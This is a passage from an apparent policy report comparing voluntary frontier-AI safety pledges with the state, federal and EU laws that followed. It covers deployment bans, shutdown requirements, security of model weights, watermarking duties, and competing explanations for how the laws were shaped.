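New York came closest to a real ban on deploying dangerous models. An early New York State Senate print of the bill counted a company's own use of a model as deployment, except for purposes such as training and testing, so a company couldn't avoid the ban by keeping a dangerous model in-house. California's act and New York's final text define deploying as making a model available to somebody else. Even the ban in the early print was narrower than the Seoul promise, which also covers developing a model.

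The Future of Privacy Forum's *TFAIA RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2025) lists the ban on unreasonable risks in New York's June bill as the first difference from California's bill, and labels it "Strict Liability". The label probably overstates what the ban would have done. Strict liability normally makes a company responsible however careful it was, but because the ban covered only *unreasonable* risks, a company could have argued in court that it had acted reasonably.

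The AI Alliance, an industry group, objected that developers can't foresee every harm their products could cause and said that advanced models would probably not be offered in New York (reported in IAPP's *NY sends AI frontier model bill to the governor's desk*). The first objection has limited force because the ban covered only unreasonable risks of mass casualties or a billion dollars in damage. The threat to leave is a more serious problem for a single state, though developers would lose a large market.

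AGORA's *New York A6453 (RAISE Act)* (2025) records the ban as part of the text enacted on 19 December 2025. Hochul's amendment repealed it on 27 March 2026, so it was on the statute books for 98 days. The ban counts as stalled rather than reversed because both sides had agreed to remove it before she signed the original bill.

None of the laws in the table contains a risk threshold set by someone other than the company. At the end of the Seoul summit, 27 nations agreed to develop shared thresholds for severe risks, according to the UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*. A legislature could have written such a threshold into a ban, and outsiders could then have checked whether a company had crossed it.

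Requirements that developers be able to shut a model down have had even less success in legislation than bans on releasing one. SB 1047 would have required a full shutdown capability, but CSIS finds no such duty in the newer bills in California, Illinois, Michigan and New York. European legislators never considered such a requirement. Experts told CSIS that even committed European supporters of AI safety would have found SB 1047 too burdensome at the time.

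Under section 8 of the FRONTIER Act, the commerce secretary could step in only if a model posed an "imminent catastrophic risk", meaning one that is present or impending. A licensed outside assessor that found such a risk would have to refer it to the secretary within 72 hours, according to the summary from Rep. Lori Trahan's office. The referral would make it harder for the secretary to claim ignorance, but a model could pose an unreasonable risk for years without that risk becoming imminent.

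In April 2026, soon after dropping its general promise to pause, Anthropic chose not to release its Mythos model to the public because the model was so good at finding security flaws, and gave access only to vetted organisations. CSIS considers this consistent with the Seoul commitments but points out that no authority could have forced Anthropic to withhold the model, and that another company might have decided differently. We can't infer that the commitments caused Anthropic's restraint, since the company also had its reputation to protect.

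Two months later the federal government used an export control directive to block people who weren't US citizens from using Mythos and another Anthropic model, Fable. So the government did have some power to limit a model, but that power came from trade law, and the order restricted who could use the models without addressing their safety.

### Model weights: from a promise to guard them to a duty to describe

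Companies had the weakest public record on securing their model weights, which seems a good reason for legislators to have been strict about it. Officials also treated it as important, and the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023) called weights "the most essential part of an AI system".

The White House promise was also fairly concrete. Companies would limit access to staff whose jobs required it, run a programme to detect insider threats, and store and use model weights in a secure environment. California's act contains none of these measures. It requires a large developer to describe its "cybersecurity practices to secure unreleased model weights" from outsiders and insiders, and then to follow that description. The New York and Illinois texts use the same words.

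The wording is good evidence of where the duty came from. The White House text referred to "unreleased model weights" in 2023, the Seoul commitments repeated the phrase in 2024, and three state laws now contain it. The FRONTIER Act in the U.S. House of Representatives uses "nonpublic model weights". Drafters could have come up with the phrase independently, or they may have taken it from a company's framework. But Anthropic's 2025 proposal for a transparency law, which resembled SB 53 in other ways, left security out, as CSIS notes with surprise. Lawmakers must therefore have taken the security requirement from somewhere else.

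The public may not learn much more than before, because a company can redact whatever it must to protect its cybersecurity, as long as it explains the kind of redaction and keeps the full text for five years. If Wang and colleagues repeated their study today, a company with a heavily redacted framework might still score zero. Illinois handles this better because its auditor will see the unredacted version, though the company can require the auditor to read it on the premises and can restrict note-taking and copying.

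Theft is a bigger gap. If a foreign intelligence service copied a model's weights and studied them quietly, the company wouldn't have to report it in any of the three states. California's lawmakers seem to have narrowed this rule in one chapter of the act and forgotten to do so in another. A theft that causes loss of property is still a critical safety incident in the whistleblower chapter, but not in the reporting chapter. The FRONTIER Act would require a company to report any theft of frontier model weights.

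Only the EU turned the promise to protect model weights into a legal duty, and its code sets out how capable a thief the defences should withstand. This report scores the promise as having held in Europe and stalled in the American states, although companies there must now say something about weight security.

### Watermarks: a firm duty in a different law

California dealt with watermarking in a separate act, the California AI Transparency Act (SB 942). That is the only reason watermarking looks like a failure in the American columns of the table. Newsom signed the act in September 2024, ten days before he vetoed SB 1047. It applies to companies whose generative AI systems have more than a million monthly users or visitors, regardless of how much computation they used in training.

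The act is close to the White House promise in its details:

| White House promise, 2023 | California AI Transparency Act, 2024 |
|---|---|
| Mark AI-generated sound and pictures | Put a hidden disclosure in AI-generated images, video and audio |
| Identify the service or model that made the content | Name the provider and the system, with its version |
| Offer a tool that checks whether content came from the company's system | Offer a free detection tool |
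| No need to identify the user | The tool may not reveal personal information about the user |

These duties require a company to mark its output, and describing its approach to marking isn't enough. Each violation can cost $5,000 a day. Legislators later postponed the start date from January to August 2026.

Article 50 of the EU's AI Act requires developers to mark synthetic sound, images, video and text in a form that machines can detect. The White House promise did not cover text. The Act originally set August 2026 as the starting date for this duty too.

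The promise has held in both places, but the pledge may have had little to do with it. The European Commission had already proposed labels for deepfakes in 2021. That same year, Adobe, Microsoft and others began developing a technical standard for recording where a picture came from, and the White House and California could both have drawn on that work. Deepfakes of politicians and private people also gave legislators a reason to act that voters could understand.

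Watermarking probably became a firm duty more easily than halting dangerous models did because a company can add a mark and still sell the product. A regulator can also check for a mark in an afternoon, whereas experts may disagree for months about whether a model is too dangerous.

### Five explanations for the laws

The table shows that the pledges and the laws overlap. The ratchet hypothesis would be false without this overlap, but the overlap is also consistent with other explanations. At least five could account for the laws, and each predicts something the others don't.

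#### The pledges as a template

If legislators used the pledges as a template, we would expect them to borrow wording, cite what companies already did, and say that they were making it compulsory. California's legislators did all three. They borrowed the phrase about model weights and found that major developers had already made frameworks an industry best practice. *Senator Wiener’s Landmark AI Bill Awaits Newsom’s Decision*, from the office of the bill's sponsor, Senator Scott Wiener, mentions the voluntary commitments of Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic and says that "SB 53 codifies these voluntary commitments".

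The statement is the most direct link between promise and law in any of the states, but Wiener had a reason to make it. The governor had vetoed his last bill and had not yet signed this one, so it helped to present the new bill as something companies had already agreed to. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law?*, written after the bill became law and with less at stake, similarly describes the act as an attempt to turn years of voluntary corporate commitments into enforceable public accountability.

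Lawmakers seem to have borrowed from company practice only once, in California. New York adopted California's finding about company practice, and the Illinois bill has no opening findings on the subject. Illinois Senate Republicans' *New Law Establishes AI Safety and Transparency Standards* (2026) says legislators modelled the act on the California and New York laws. Newsom had encouraged other states to follow California by calling SB 53 a blueprint for them, according to the Future of Privacy Forum.

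#### The same people everywhere

CSIS attributes the overlap to the people and companies that worked on all the texts. If this is right, the texts should also share features that nobody had pledged, and the same names should appear in several places.

Parts of the laws did not come from the pledges. The American laws all use a computation threshold of 10^26 operations, a figure from Biden's executive order, while the pledges contain no such threshold. Most of the laws also protect whistleblowers, which neither set of pledges mentions. The European and American efforts had some people and funders in common. Rishi Bommasani of Stanford was a vice-chair of the group that wrote the EU code's transparency chapter, and he co-wrote the expert report that Newsom commissioned. According to CSIS, some of the campaign groups involved in both Europe and the American states had the same philanthropic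 funders.

This explains the similarity between the laws better than the pledges do. The pledges may still have influenced the laws, though, because people can carry a promise from one text to the next. Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Seoul Summit* reports that in May 2024 Yoshua Bengio particularly welcomed the companies' promise to halt. He then helped draft the EU code, which contains a similar rule. To show that the pledge made no difference, CSIS would need evidence that the experts had wanted the same rule before Seoul and would have got it anyway.

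#### A retreat from stricter bills

SB 53 may simply be a cut-down version of SB 1047. If so, one would expect the same sponsors to return with a weaker bill after a defeat, and other states to copy whatever finally passed.

The prediction fits California very well, since Wiener wrote both bills. CSIS also describes a "lock-in effect", in which the bills in New York and Massachusetts quickly became more like California's once California had settled on its milder text. California's legislature had already voted for a stricter bill, which is good evidence that the state would have passed some kind of law without the pledges.

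But the retreat after the veto doesn't fully explain why Wiener chose to require published frameworks. He could have proposed a licensing scheme for the very largest models, or a law on liability. Newsom's experts recommended published frameworks, and the fact that companies already had them also helps to explain his choice. Nor does the retreat explain what happened in Illinois, where legislators started from California's text and made it stricter.

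#### Frightening models and real incidents

If dangerous capabilities drove the laws, legislators would be likely to cite them and to tighten rules soon after a scare. Wiener's press release quotes the expert group's warning that evidence of weapons risks and loss of control had grown in the few months between its draft and final reports. The act's findings also mention hacking, biological attacks and loss of control.

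In Washington, the scare over Mythos led to more voluntary cooperation rather than the predicted law. After the model's restricted release, Kevin Hassett, the president's chief economic adviser, said the administration was studying an order so that models would be released only "after they've been proven safe". But the order Trump signed in June was voluntary. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the federal body that tests models, also made new testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI.

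The summer's hacks could not have caused the Illinois audit requirement, because the legislature had finished its bill by 29 May and the attack on Hugging Face came in July. Mythos could have influenced the final votes. Incidents better explain when governments act than what they require. The hacks were failures to contain a model, and publishing a framework is not an obvious remedy for that.

#### Industry's wish for one rule

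Companies may also support one law to avoid many others. If so, their support should grow as more states pass laws, and should depend on federal preemption. Brookings reports that OpenAI and Google didn't oppose SB 53 but stressed the need for preemption. OpenAI's proposal for "reverse federalism" and the FRONTIER Act came in the summer of 2026, after two states had enacted laws and as a third was doing so.

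The states anticipated this. California, New York and Illinois all allow officials to accept equivalent federal rules on incident reports in place of their own. Illinois adds a condition that the federal rules must require independent audits too, so a company can't use a weaker federal rule to avoid the audit. (Congress could still override the condition.)

This is the best explanation for companies' interest in a federal bill, but it can't explain SB 53, because no other state had enacted a frontier safety law when California did.

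#### What would have happened without the pledges?

These explanations are compatible. Without the pledges, California would very probably still have passed a law, for the reasons above. It might even have passed a similar one, since drafters could have copied the few safety frameworks that companies published before the Seoul summit.

Without the pledges, it would have been harder to call safety frameworks an industry best practice, because the Seoul deadline seems to have prompted several more companies to publish one. The pledges therefore probably influenced what the law requires by making a practice of a few companies look normal, which left the others less to object to. This doesn't show that voluntary commitments generally lead to binding law.

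The EU would have passed the AI Act without the voluntary pledges, and their influence there is mostly limited to the code of practice. In the United States, the pledges have not yet led to a federal statute.

### Did the pledges set a ceiling?

Some critics accept that the pledges influenced the laws but object that they limited what legislatures could ask for. CSIS's comparison of bills partly supports this view. The most demanding American bills failed, while modest ones that mirrored industry practice became law. CSIS calls the measures with the most support a "minimum common denominator".

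Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) describes what the states lost by settling for this approach. The group prefers the RAISE bill that New York's legislature had passed, because it would have given the state some recourse against companies that failed to protect the public. It also wants federal agencies to be able to set and update binding standards, which it suggests could draw on best practices from the companies' own commitments. The group therefore accepts copying from companies, but objects to doing so only once and leaving the company free to rewrite the document.

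Critics give the American laws too much credit in one respect. Even if the pledges set the most that the law would require, these laws require less. Companies promised to guard their model weights, test their models and halt if necessary, but the states only require them to describe what they do about these things.

However, cost could explain why legislators avoided strict duties, even if they never considered the pledges. Cheap duties pass more easily than expensive ones, and most of what companies already do is cheap for them to continue. Testing the two explanations requires duties for which they predict different results. Whistleblower protection costs companies little, and California and Illinois both require it even though companies never promised it at the White House or in Seoul. Companies did promise to halt a dangerous model, which could be extremely expensive, and no state requires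 it. Cost predicts both results, while the pledges predict neither. Newsom's veto message and the trade groups' letter also suggest that cost mattered, since both complained about burdens.

Two duties are a small sample. Strong protection for model weights fits the same pattern, but watermarking doesn't fit perfectly, because it became law even though it costs something.

The usual reply to the ceiling objection is that Illinois went further than the companies had. The text of its act strengthens this reply, because much of the audit section comes from one that New York abandoned. The early version of New York's bill required an annual "independent audit of compliance", a detailed assessment of the company's internal controls and the lead auditor's signature. Illinois requires all three in almost the same words. It adds that neither the auditor nor the company may have a financial interest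 in the other and that the auditor's fee can't depend on the result. The FRONTIER Act then repeats the rule on financial interests and other parts of the Illinois text.

New York's legislators deleted a provision in 2025 that became law in Illinois a year later and was part of a federal bill within weeks. Failed bills can also serve as templates. This is hard to reconcile with a fixed ceiling. It also weakens the case that the pledges caused the laws, because the most demanding duty in any of the three state laws came from legislators rather than from a company's promise.

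But Illinois only raised the standard for checking compliance, and an auditor who checks compliance can't make a company adopt better rules. No state has gone further than California on substance since Newsom vetoed SB 1047. The EU has gone further by putting four duties to act in the statute itself, and its law didn't start from the pledges. That comparison gives the critics some support, though the EU's parliament also insisted on binding rules, and the EU had few leading AI companies of its own to lose.

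The ceiling objection is therefore wrong about audits and, so far, right about halting. It accurately describes the result in the states, but the evidence suggests that the main causes were the cost of the duties and the governors' caution, and that the companies' promises played at most a minor part.
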